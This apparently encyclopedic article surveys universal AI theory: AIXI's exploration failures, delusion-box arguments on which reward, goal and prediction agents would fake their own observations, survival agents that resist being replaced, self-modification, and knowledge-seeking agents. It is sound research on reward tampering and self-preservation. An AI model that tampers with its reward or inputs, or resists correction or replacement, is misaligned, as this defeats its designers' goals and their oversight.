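# Knowledge-seeking universal agents and their attraction to random noise

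## AIXI and the ideas needed to follow the argument

A knowledge-seeking agent is a mathematical model of an ideal decision-maker whose only goal is to learn how its environment works. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau proposed the first one in 2011. It is a kind of universal agent, an idealised agent that weighs every environment in a very large class, typically everything a computer program could simulate, and plans optimally under that uncertainty. Nobody can build such an agent, because its calculations would never finish, but theorists use the model to work out how a very capable agent would behave with a given goal. Orseau's first knowledge-seeking agents are flawed because they treat whatever they cannot predict as something still to learn, so they can go on watching a source of random noise for ever.

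All this work builds on AIXI, a universal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI maximises reward, a number it receives from outside. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) placed its new agent halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, in which a predictor watches a sequence without acting on it. One motive was that an agent that seeks knowledge needs no "teacher" to hand out rewards. The other was a defect in how AIXI explores, which takes some technical background to explain.

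### Actions, observations and environments

At each step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ from a finite list and the environment returns an observation oₜ. For AIXI, each observation includes a number rₜ, the reward. The history h is the sequence of actions and observations so far, a₁o₁a₂o₂ and so on. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the agent and environment as two computers joined by two tapes, with each reading what the other writes. Each also has a private work tape, so the agent has to infer the environment's state from the observations it receives.

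The simplest environment is a computer program that reads actions and writes observations, and always answers the same actions in the same way. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) obtains every environment of this kind from a single universal computer. When the contents of its program tape are fixed, the computer acts as one such environment, and it must answer each action before it reads the next.

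Modeling dice and noisy sensors requires a broader definition of an environment than a deterministic program. In the general definition, an environment ν gives the probability ν(o | h, a) of each observation o after history h and next action a. A deterministic program is the special case where every probability is 0 or 1. Hutter points out that these probabilities can be read in two ways. The world may really be random, or it may be deterministic while the agent doesn't know which deterministic world it is in. We can't tell from the probability alone which reading applies.

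The definition drops several assumptions that ordinary reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error) makes. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) explains that the universal setting does not assume that the agent sees the full state of the world, that the latest state determines what can happen next, or that the agent can always return to an earlier state. An environment may contain a trap, which is a state that the agent can never leave and in which it can learn or achieve nothing more.

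### Short descriptions and the prior

Before its first action, the agent needs a starting belief about which environment it faces. AIXI bases that belief on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of one million ones has a very short program, such as "print 1 a million times". A string of one million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, so the program has to contain the whole string. This is because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. At any given length, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

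K depends on the programming language, but switching between universal languages changes it by at most a constant. No algorithm can compute K, which is a more serious limitation. A search can approach K from above by finding shorter programs, without ever establishing that it has found the shortest. This makes AIXI incomputable too.

An environment has a complexity too: K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. AIXI's prior weight for an environment is

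w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its starting weight, so an environment that takes 30 bits to describe starts with about a millionth of the weight of one that takes 10. This weighting is a quantitative form of Occam's razor, and it gives every computable environment a starting weight above zero. Hutter's own formula sums 2^(−length) over all programs that fit the history, which amounts to much the same thing.

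The agent's prediction is the average of all the environments' predictions, weighted by its current belief in each. This average is the mixture, ξ:

ξ(o | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(o | h, a), summed over all environments ν.

When an observation o arrives, Bayes' rule updates each weight:

new w(ν) = old w(ν) · ν(o | h, a) / ξ(o | h, a).

An environment's weight rises if it assigned the observation a higher probability than the mixture did, and falls if it assigned a lower one. An environment that assigned the observation zero probability has zero weight from then on.

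A toy class of four environments illustrates the arithmetic. The agent has two buttons, A and B, and each press returns a 0 or a 1. Suppose the environments have the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111, which are one, two, three and three bits long. The agent presses A and sees a 0.

| Environment | Prior weight | Probability of 0 after pressing A | Weight after seeing 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buttons give 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 8/11 |
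| Both buttons give 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| A gives 0, B gives 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 2/11 |
| Each press is a fair coin flip | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/11 |

Before the press, the mixture gave a 0 the probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 11/16, and dividing by that number produces the last column. The first environment is four times as probable as the third both before and after the press. A thousand more presses of A would not change this ratio, because the two environments' predictions differ only for B. What the agent learns depends on its actions, which distinguishes it from a passive predictor.

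Two standard measures quantify such beliefs. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution p is. It is the probability-weighted average of −log₂ p, or −Σ p log₂ p. The prior in the table has an entropy of 1.75 bits, which is also the average length of the four codes and the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the true environment. Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), measures how far a distribution p is from another distribution q. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. With the updated weights as p and the prior as q, the divergence is about 0.45 bits. The order matters, since swapping the two would make the divergence infinite because the updated weights give zero probability to an environment that the prior gave a quarter.

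The same updating works on the infinite class of all computable environments. Solomonoff proved that, for passive sequences, the expected total over all time of the squared differences between the mixture's predictions and the true probabilities is at most about 0.35 · K(μ), where μ is the true source. Because this total is finite, the differences shrink to zero. Hutter extended the result to environments with actions, for whatever sequence of actions the agent actually takes.

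### Planning, and reward as one utility among many

AIXI chooses actions by looking ahead. Let V(h) be the most reward it can expect from history h up to some last step m, the horizon. Then

V(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(o | h, a) · [r(o) + V(hao)], summed over all observations o,

with V equal to zero once step m has passed. For each action, the agent goes through the possible observations, adds the reward now to the best it could do afterwards, and averages with the mixture's probabilities. It takes the action with the highest average. Because V appears on both sides, the rule unfolds into a tree in which the agent picks a maximum at its own turns and an average at the environment's. Many later papers replace the fixed horizon by discounting, which makes later rewards count for less.

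Suppose the reward in the button example is the bit that appears. The agent has pressed A, seen a 0, and has two presses left. If it presses B, a 1 appears with probability 5/22. The weight then moves to the environment where B gives 1, and a second press of B gives an average reward of 0.9. Over the two remaining presses, the expected total reward is 10/22 if the agent presses B first and 6/22 if it presses A first, so it presses B. The agent needs no separate instruction to experiment because the later terms of the sum include the value of finding out about B.

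The same rule works if the reward r(o) inside the brackets is replaced by u(hao), where the utility function u assigns a number to each history. The agent can then plan for any goal that can be expressed as a function of its history. Reward is the special case in which u depends only on the latest observation, so a reward-maximising agent might have reason to rewrite its own observations if it had a hypothetical device known as a delusion box. Aslanides and colleagues note that knowledge-seeking agents differ from a Bayesian reward-maximiser only in the choice of u.

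The substitution needs some care. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note that Orseau's framework hinted at a general class of utility functions without developing it rigorously, and they give a rigorous version that covers every continuous utility function. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if events far enough in the future cannot change its value by much. Without continuity, a best policy may not exist. In their example, an agent receives a single undiscounted payment of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t. It should press eventually, but at every step it does better to wait one more.

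### Why AIXI may stop exploring

Every reward-seeking learner has to divide its time between exploitation, collecting reward in ways it already knows, and exploration, trying things that might turn out better. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that exploration sacrifices immediate reward and can end in a trap. AIXI appears to balance the two by itself, as it did with button B. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as a strength that AIXI explores where it expects the result to be useful and stops when it is sufficiently certain about the environment.

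But the certainty may be misplaced. Suppose one lever is known to give a reward of 1/2 at every step. A second lever gives nothing the first time, but with probability p, pulling it once unlocks a reward of 1 at every later step. Each reward counts for nine tenths as much as the same reward one step earlier. Staying with the known lever is then worth 5 in total, and testing the other is worth 4.5 + 4.5p, so testing is better only if p is above 1/9. An agent that sets p at 1/20 declines to test, which is the right choice given its beliefs. But as long as it declines, it gets no evidence about the second lever, so p never changes and it never tests. If the lever would in fact have worked, the agent loses 1/2 per step forever.

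Asymptotic optimality requires an agent's value to approach that of an agent that knows the true environment. The strong form requires this at every late step, and the weak form only on average over time. Hutter conjectured that AIXI satisfies the weak form, but Orseau refuted this in 2010 (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011, *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*). The key idea of Orseau's proof was that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and the result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over the computable environments. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017) gives a later form of the theorem, in which there is always some environment where the agent's value ends up exactly one half below the optimum and stays there.

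Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent can meet the strong form of this standard across all deterministic computable environments, at least when the discount function is computable. They also constructed an agent that meets the weak form in those environments under geometric discounting, by adding deliberate exploration to something like AIXI. So at least part of AIXI's shortfall comes from how it explores.

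A badly chosen prior makes matters much worse. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) start from any computable policy and build an environment that behaves just like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. They then construct what they call a dogmatic prior by giving this environment most of the weight. The prior still counts as universal because every other environment keeps a positive weight. Following the policy produces no evidence against this environment, and the agent keeps following the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny amount of reward from doing so. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI could face a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit and still get only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing.

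A passive predictor avoids this problem because data keep arriving whatever it believes, and a poor choice of universal language causes only a limited number of extra errors. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but can stay wrong about the consequences of other actions. Leike and Hutter concede that the languages behind their bad priors are unnatural, though nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Their result, unlike Orseau's theorem, relies on a contrived prior. It rules out any guarantee that holds for all universal priors, but does not show that a sensible prior would behave so badly.

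The usual remedy is to add an exploration mechanism to the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random, in proportion to its weight, and acts for a while as if it were the true one. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds bursts of knowledge-seeking to a reward-maximiser. The journal version of *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (Orseau, 2014) cites both AIXI's convergence to suboptimal behaviour and its dependence on a teacher. Orseau's more radical response was to make knowledge itself the agent's utility, so that the agent gives up nothing by exploring.

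## 2011: why agents driven by reward, goals or prediction deceive themselves

AIXI receives its reward as part of its observations. A physical agent would receive those observations through sensors and wires, which it might learn to tamper with. Rats did something similar in an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, neglecting food to keep sending current into the pleasure centres of their brains. Researchers call this wireheading, in both animals and machines.

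### The delusion box

In 2011 Orseau and the computer scientist Mark Ring asked which universal agents would do the same. Their paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, split the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world the designers care about. The delusion box sits between that world and the agent, and can rewrite every observation before the agent receives it.

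The agent's action has two parts as well. An ordinary action goes to the inner environment, and a small program d goes to the box. The inner environment answers with an observation oᵉ, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result:

o = d(oᵉ).

At first the program is the identity function, which passes every observation through unchanged. The agent can later replace it with one that always sets the reward to 1, or one that plays back a fixed sequence regardless of what happens in the world. The inner environment has no access to the program, so it cannot penalise the agent for sending a particular one.

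The agent does not know at first that its actions have two parts. To it, the inner environment and the box together are one computable environment among many, and it has to learn about the box as it learns about anything else.

### Three agents that use the box

Ring and Orseau kept AIXI's planning rule and changed only the utility function and the weight given to later steps. Their reward agent is AIXI with any prior. Its utility is the latest reward, a number between 0 and 1, and every step up to a fixed horizon counts equally.

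Let P(DB) be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves it alone. Using the box yields a reward of 1 at every step if the box exists, so it is worth at least P(DB) per step, even if the attempt earns nothing in a world without a box. Leaving the box alone is worth r̄ if the box exists and at the very most 1 if it doesn't. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

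P(DB) > P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1,

which rearranges to

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71, when r̄ is 0.6, and about 0.91 when r̄ is 0.9. An agent that already does well needs more confidence in the box, but the threshold is below 1 whenever r̄ is.

The real threshold is probably much lower, because the derivation assumes that a world without a box would give the full reward. If honest behaviour yields r̄ with or without a box, the threshold falls to r̄, which is 0.6 in the example. The agent can also try the box for one step and return to honest behaviour if nothing happens. With 1,000 steps left, it loses 0.6 in reward if the trial fails and gains 400 if it succeeds, so the trial is worthwhile once P(DB) is above about 0.0015.

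The goal agent gets a utility of 1 at the step when it reaches its goal and 0 at every other step. It can reach the goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value. The designers have to define the goal in terms of observations, such as a screen that reports a finished task. Suppose that the shortest sequence of observations that meets the definition has k steps, and that doing the task takes ℓ actions. Faking the sequence is worth at least P(DB) · 2^(−k), and doing the task is worth at most 2^(−ℓ). The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

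P(DB) > 2^(k − ℓ).

If three faked observations are enough and the real task takes ten actions, the threshold is 2^(−7), or 1/128. Each further action the task requires halves the threshold. The box is therefore most attractive for long tasks with a short proof of completion, which include much of the work people would want to hand over. Under this argument, the agent has no reason to cheat if the honest route is as short as the fake one.

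The prediction agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. While learning to understand a complicated world, it would make mistakes, which earn no utility. If there are two possible observations and the agent predicts the more likely one, each mistake rules out environments that held at least half of the remaining weight. The agent can therefore make up to 1,000 mistakes in an environment that started with a weight of 2^(−1000).

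The agent can become confident that it has a delusion box long before it has learned everything else about its environment. It can then program the box to show a 0 at every step, and it will never make another prediction error. This constant input is the best one for the agent because its utility function counts correct predictions regardless of their difficulty.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and support them with "arguments", reserving "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) also describes the arguments as formally written but incomplete as proofs. Their main assumption is that the agent has already explored enough to make P(DB) as high as necessary. AIXI can stop exploring too early, so a particular AIXI agent might never find the delusion box. Designers could hardly rely on this, because the agent would have to stay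 ignorant of the box.

The reward agent loses less by using the box than the other two agents do. It needs to change only one number, so it can still receive accurate information about everything else. The goal agent and the prediction agent have to replace the whole observation, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau compare the agents' use of the box to human drug use, and find the blinded agents closer to the human case. They also argue that a fourth agent, whose utility is knowledge, would not use the box consistently.

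### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far, using the box poses no risk to the agent, because nothing in the world can harm it. Ring and Orseau removed this protection by putting the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read the code and change it. Each action also includes the code that the agent proposes to run next, and the environment returns the code that will actually run.

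The companion paper *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) had taken a smaller step in this direction by letting the environment read the agent's code but not write it. It also introduced the Simpleton Gambit, which offers the agent more reward than it could get in any other way if it turns itself into a "simpleton" that can only repeat a default action. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* entry explains, a utility maximiser accepts because the offer has the highest utility available. If the promised reward isn't real, the agent has given up its ability to act and gets very little.

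An agent whose code can be modified can "die" in the sense that other code replaces it. Ring and Orseau defined a survival agent, whose utility is 1 as long as its original code is running and 0 otherwise. They then argued that the best reward agent behaves exactly like the best survival agent, for a simple case in which only two programs can ever run. These are the reward agent's original code, which sets the box to show a reward of 1, and a simpleton that sets it to show 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is running, which matches the survival agent's utility function. Since the original code can always get a reward of 1 from the box, it only has to avoid being replaced.

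The argument also requires the true reward to remain visible elsewhere in the observation, so that the agent loses no information by faking the number. It applies only to agents that already know their environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent ends up behaving the same way, but they don't show it.

The result also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Ring and Orseau's rewards run from 0 to 1, so the simpleton's 0 is the worst possible outcome. On a scale from −1 to 0, it would be the best, and the agent would have a strong reason to give up its code. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) show that shifting the reward scale can also radically change how AIXI behaves. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Martin et al. interpret the shortfall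 as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die.

An agent whose only goal is to survive benefits from exploring, because it can avoid dangers better when it understands them. But it may stop exploring too soon. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores the code. Once the agent assigns a high enough probability to being in such an environment, it never takes that action again, even if the action has since become harmless.

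The other two agents face a harder choice when they are mortal. The goal agent needs real observations to stay out of danger, but it has to block them to fake reaching its goal. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first look for a safe state, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. For the prediction agent, the information that would keep it alive also causes prediction errors, so it loses utility whenever it looks at the world.

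All of this work assumes, unrealistically, that an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs the agent's code. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed this assumption by defining a measure of intelligence for agents whose code the environment runs, within its limits of time and space. Theorists are still working on the separation between agent and world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations. Researchers had usually assumed that this version would fail, but had not proved it.

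### Learning what to value

Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that reward agents would alter their surroundings to obtain reward, whether or not that served their designers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses an alternative that Dewey called an observation-utility maximiser. A reward agent predicts the number its reward signal will show. An observation-utility maximiser applies its own utility function to the future it predicts, so it gains nothing by seizing the device that issues rewards. According to *Embedded Agency*, this change removes the problem, whereas a reward agent keeps working against one safeguard after another.

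That holds for tampering with the score, but not for tampering with the observations. Ring and Orseau's goal agent also applies a fixed function to its observations, and it still fakes them.

Dewey's larger proposal was an agent that doesn't know its utility function at the start. This value learner has a pool of candidate utility functions U and a rule that gives the probability of each, given the history. It scores a possible future h as

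Σ P(U | h) · U(h), summed over all candidates U.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *value learners and wireheading*, illustrates this with a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich without knowing whether they are at home or at work. In this example, a correct delivery is worth 1, both places are equally likely and checking subtracts 0.1. Flying straight to one of them has an expected value of 0.5. Checking first has an expected value of 0.9 if the drone scores each future by what it would know by then. If it kept using its present fifty-fifty beliefs, it would value checking at only 0.4 and would never check.

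The rule P(U | h) is a fixed part of the agent's definition, so the agent cannot overwrite it as it might overwrite a number in memory. As the post points out, a fixed rule for choosing among utility functions amounts to a single, more complicated utility function over histories. The difficulty now lies in writing the rule, because the designers have to specify in advance what counts as evidence about values.

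In practice, much of that evidence would come from people, whom the agent can influence. The post suggests asking whether the agent would gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. *Embedded Agency* has a similar example, in which the agent gives people a drug that makes them easier to satisfy. To fix this, the post proposes that the agent predict the evidence with a model that leaves out its own influence on it. The agent would then ignore something it could otherwise know, which the post admits is a strange way to reason.

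Approximating an agent by limiting it to N steps of lookahead creates another problem. The agent has reason to make its next self look only N − 1 steps ahead, so that both plan to the same end point. If it did this at every step, it would eventually have no foresight.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes Dewey's idea, among others, as "speculative or vague" and offers a concrete version of it. Its agent treats the reward signal as evidence about a true but unknown utility function. If the agent tampered with the signal to produce a reward, that reward would be poor evidence, and obtaining it would not be the goal.

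### Utility computed on an inferred model

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, began with how people avoid deluding themselves. Someone who cares about their dogs can judge that the dogs are content in the kitchen without seeing or hearing them. The judgement comes from a mental model of the house. Hibbard gave an artificial agent the same two steps. It first uses its history of actions and observations to infer q, the single most probable model of the environment. It then computes its utility from the model's internal states:

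u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z), summed over the possible sequences z of internal states.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains a bit s that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random one. The agent sees s unless it switches on a delusion box, which shows it a bit that the agent chooses instead. Its utility is 1 whenever its previous action correctly predicted s. With the box off, the agent predicts s with certainty on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so its utility averages 0.875. With the box on, it can't see s and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

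Hibbard's agent is very close to Ring and Orseau's prediction agent, which does use the box, but it has to predict a bit in the world rather than whatever reaches its sensors. It learns to tell the bit from its observation of the bit during a training period. It overrides its observation for a step or two, stops, and finds the old value still there, so something other than the observation must have stored it.

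In a second example, the agent has to infer a variable it never sees from two others. Random changes disrupt the sequence on about one step in a hundred, so the agent can't learn the pattern once and then stop observing. Hibbard concedes that the argument against using the box no longer applies in a deterministic world that the agent has already modelled perfectly, because the agent gains nothing from further observation.

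The proposal rests on these two examples, which Hibbard says don't amount to a proof for any broad class of agents. The designers also have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only describe what the agent should look for. A function such as "1 when John Smith is healthy" works only if the agent can find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and to his health. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. If the designers know nothing about the environment, they cannot write such a function.

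The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and is shot while drying their hair. Hibbard thinks an agent with such a poor model would fail in simpler ways than wireheading. But no known algorithm finds the most probable model, so any real agent would use an approximation.

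### Utility over whole histories

In late 2012 Anja Heinisch, a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, suggested replacing the sum of rewards in AIXI's formula with a utility function over the whole history up to the horizon. A history includes the agent's own actions, so the function can give a low score to any history in which the agent tampers with its inputs. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues consider this the main advantage of utility functions over rewards. The drawback is that the designers have to decide in advance how good every possible history would be, whereas the designers of a reward agent can see what it does before deciding how much to reward it.

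Heinisch also considered what happens if the utility function can change, whether by accident, through a programmer's correction or by the agent's own choice. He compared three ways for the agent to score its plans. Suppose an agent with ten steps left is offered the Simpleton Gambit. Its present utility function assigns 0.6 to the history that follows a refusal and 0.1 to a history spent as a simpleton. The simpleton's utility function assigns 1 to everything. The first three rows of the table show Heinisch's agents, and the fourth shows one suggested by readers of the proposal.

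| How the agent scores a plan | Refuse | Accept | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present function, as if it would go on acting as before | 0.6 | 0.6 | No preference |
| By adding up the scores from the function in force at each step | 6 | At least 9 | Accepts |
| By the function in force at the end | 0.6 | 1 | Accepts |
| By its present function, allowing for how it will act after the change | 0.6 | 0.1 | Refuses |

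The agent in the first row doesn't see that accepting would change its later behaviour, so it makes plans it won't carry out. It notices the gambit only if its utility function refers to the change. Heinisch rejected the agent in the third row because it would wirehead at every opportunity, and tentatively preferred the one in the second row. But with these numbers, the second-row agent accepts the gambit whenever it has three or more steps left.

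Everitt and colleagues later proved that the fourth approach is the right one. They showed that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function. In one of their examples, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it send a command to change its utility function to a constant 1. If the agent meets this condition, it leaves the bug alone, because a future in which it no longer tries to win has low utility by its current utility function.

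Hibbard had already shown that at least one optimal policy leaves the utility function unchanged, and Everitt and colleagues showed that essentially all optimal policies do. Their proof assumes that changes to the agent don't affect what it observes. Hibbard's proof assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's code, which rules out the setting of Ring and Orseau's survival agent.

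### Utility over programs

Alex Mennen, another participant in the online discussion, objected that Heinisch's utility function still takes in only what the agent does and sees. It can forbid tampering, but the agent will exploit any gap in the prohibition. Mennen's variant defines utility on the program q that generates the world, together with the agent's actions. These determine everything that happens, including what the agent never observes. The value of a plan is then

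Σ 2^(−length of q) · U(q, actions), summed over all programs q that fit the history.

Faking an observation changes what the agent sees but nothing else that happens when the program runs, so it doesn't raise the utility. Mennen concluded that such an agent would not be in danger of wireheading.

This is even harder for the designers, because their function has to recognise whatever they care about inside any program. Evidence may not help the agent either, because two programs can give the same observations whatever the agent does, while only one of them contains the people it should be helping. No experiment would change the ratio between their weights, so the agent's choices would depend on which program happened to be shorter.

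Critics of the proposal raised the related problem that if the world is at least as complex as the agent, the agent's mixture may contain no exact copy of the world. Approximate programs would then gain weight by predicting observations well, but they could still be badly wrong about the unobserved things that the utility function scores.

Heinisch replied that the two proposals can express the same preferences. Averaging Mennen's utility over the programs, weighted by the agent's current belief in each, gives an ordinary utility function over histories, although it is harder to compute. Wyeth and Hutter have since defined a general class of utility functions that includes both Mennen's and Hibbard's proposals. Heinisch also offered a proof that an agent with a well-specified utility function never chooses to build a delusion box. The proof assumes that the designers have already identified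 every environment in which some action would build one and given that action a utility of zero there, which nobody knows how to do.

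## 2011 to 2014: an agent whose utility is knowledge

The reward, goal and prediction agents use the delusion box because fake observations can satisfy their utility functions as well as real ones. In the same paper, Ring and Orseau described a fourth agent, which gets its utility from ruling out possible environments. To do that, it needs observations that would differ between those environments. A fixed sequence played by the box doesn't help because it would be the same in all of them.

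### Utility from ruling out environments

Ring and Orseau treat every possible environment as a deterministic program. A program is consistent with a history if it would have returned the same observations in response to the same actions. They write ρ(h) for the total prior weight of all the programs consistent with the history h, and the agent's utility function is

u(h) = −ρ(h).

At the start every program is consistent, so ρ(h) is 1 and the utility is −1. When an observation contradicts a program, that program's weight is permanently removed from the sum, and the utility rises towards 0. It never reaches 0, because the true environment's weight always stays in the sum.

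The agent counts this utility at only one step, a fixed distance m in the future. It makes no difference when the agent learns something, as long as it has learned it by then.

The two-button example from the first section also works here if a fourth deterministic environment replaces the coin flip. Suppose the agent presses A and sees a 0, then presses B and sees a 1.

| Environment | Prior weight | Consistent after A gives 0 | Consistent after B gives 1 |
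|---|---|---|---|
| Both buttons give 0 | 1/2 | Yes | No |
| Both buttons give 1 | 1/4 | No | No |
| A gives 0, B gives 1 | 1/8 | Yes | Yes |
| A gives 1, B gives 0 | 1/8 | No | No |
| Total weight, ρ(h) | 1 | 5/8 | 1/8 |

After the first press, the agent's utility is −0.625. A second press of A could only return another 0, leaving the utility unchanged. A press of B returns a 0 with probability 4/5, which leaves a weight of 1/2, or a 1 with probability 1/5, which leaves 1/8. The average utility of pressing B is −(4/5 · 1/2 + 1/5 · 1/8) = −0.425, so the agent presses B.

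Either result of pressing B identifies the environment completely, but one gives a utility of −1/2 and the other −1/8. The agent scores higher when the true environment was less probable to begin with. Under AIXI's prior, more complex environments are less probable. A program of L bits contributes 2^(−L) to ρ(h), so once ρ(h) is below 2^(−L), the agent has ruled out every program of L bits or fewer. Ring and Orseau therefore describe the agent as trying to maximise the Kolmogorov complexity of its knowledge about the environment. They also describe it as in many ways the opposite of the prediction agent, because it learns most when an observation violates its expectations.

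### Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA

Orseau developed the idea in later work, which includes two versions of the agent that score each observation as it arrives. Both use the mixture's probability for the observation. In a deterministic class, this is the share of the remaining weight that survives the observation. The two utility functions are

Square-KSA: u = −ξ(o | h, a)

Shannon-KSA: u = −log₂ ξ(o | h, a)

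where KSA stands for knowledge-seeking agent. When the agent plans, it averages these utilities with the mixture's probabilities:

Square-KSA: −Σ ξ(o | h, a)²

Shannon-KSA: −Σ ξ(o | h, a) · log₂ ξ(o | h, a).

The second sum is the entropy of the agent's prediction. The first is a similar measure of uncertainty, which rises from −1 when one observation is certain to −1/N when N observations are equally likely. Both agents therefore choose the actions whose results they are most unsure of, so they are known as entropy-seeking agents. In the example, after A has given a 0, Square-KSA expects −0.68 from pressing B and −1 from pressing A again. Shannon-KSA expects 0.72 bits from B and none from A.

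Those 0.72 bits are also the entropy of the agent's beliefs before it presses B, when it gives the two remaining environments probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5. Pressing B reduces that entropy to zero. Leike notes that seeking entropy and seeking information about which environment is true are equivalent in any class of deterministic environments.

If Shannon-KSA adds up its utilities without discounting, the total is −log₂ ρ(h), because ρ(h), the weight that is left, is the product of the surviving shares. In the table, the 0 from A has a utility of 0.68 bits and the 1 from B has a utility of 2.32 bits. The total is 3 bits, which matches the remaining weight of 1/8, or 2^(−3).

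This also limits the agent's total utility. In a deterministic world μ, ρ(h) never falls below μ's prior weight, 2^(−K(μ)), so the agent can collect at most K(μ) bits over its whole life. If the world takes 500 bits to describe, the limit is 500 bits, whatever the agent does.

The two agents differ most in how they value rare events. Square-KSA assigns a utility of −0.001 to an observation with a probability of one in a thousand and −0.000001 to one with a probability of one in a million, a negligible difference. Shannon-KSA assigns the same observations about 10 and 20 bits. Its utility for a single observation has no upper limit, although the average over N possible observations cannot exceed log₂ N.

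This can change what the agents do. Suppose there are two levers, and the first always rules out half of the remaining weight. The second has a 4/5 chance of ruling out a fifth of it, and a 1/5 chance of showing one of 200 equally likely readings, each of which leaves a thousandth of the weight. On average the first lever leaves 0.5 of the weight and the second leaves 0.64, so Square-KSA pulls the first. Shannon-KSA expects 1 bit from the first and 2.25 bits from the second, so it pulls the second.

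In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found a flaw in Shannon-KSA that occurs even when each environment can return only one observation for each action. Some programs stop producing output, so the mixture's probabilities sum to less than 1. Their example has two equally likely environments and two actions. After the first action, the environment ends with probability 0.9, and otherwise returns a 0 in one environment and a 1 in the other. After the second action, the environment ends with probability 0.5, and otherwise returns a 0 in both.

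The agent can tell the environments apart only by taking the first action. The mixture gives each of that action's two possible observations a probability of 0.05, so the entropy formula gives 0.43 bits. The second action has one possible observation, with a probability of 0.5, so the formula gives 0.5 bits. The agent therefore picks the second action and learns nothing. Rescaling each action's probabilities to add up to 1 fixes this, because the first action is then worth 1 bit and the second is worth 0.

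### Why the box does not satisfy this agent

Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box compares ρ(Q_B), the weight of all the environments that contain a box, with ρ(q_b), the weight of the true environment, which is one of them.

Suppose the agent programs the box to play a fixed sequence. Every environment with a box then returns the same sequence, whatever its inner world is like. The sequence rules out none of these environments, so ρ(h) cannot fall below ρ(Q_B). If the agent leaves the box alone, different inner worlds return different observations, and ρ(h) can fall towards ρ(q_b). This value is lower, so the agent does better by looking at the world.

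For example, suppose 1,024 environments with a box share a tenth of the prior weight equally, and each real observation rules out half of those that remain. After ten steps, ρ(h) is still at least 0.1 if the agent has faked its observations, but these environments contribute only about 0.0001 to it if the agent has made real ones.

Ring and Orseau conclude that the *optimal* knowledge-seeking agent will not *consistently* use the box. The claim does not cover suboptimal agents or rule out occasional use.

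The optimal agent already knows which environment it is in. It predicts the results of its actions with the true environment, but still computes its utility with ρ, as if it had started ignorant. It resembles a teacher who knows the answer and picks the experiments that would teach a beginner the most. Ring and Orseau expect an ignorant agent to behave similarly, but their argument doesn't establish this. Such an agent first has to discover that there is a box and that part of each action goes to it.

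The learning agent also has good reason to try the box. If it sends the box a program and sees the programmed output, it rules out every environment without a box. The agent can get this useful knowledge only by faking an observation. After a few trials, though, it can learn little more from the box.

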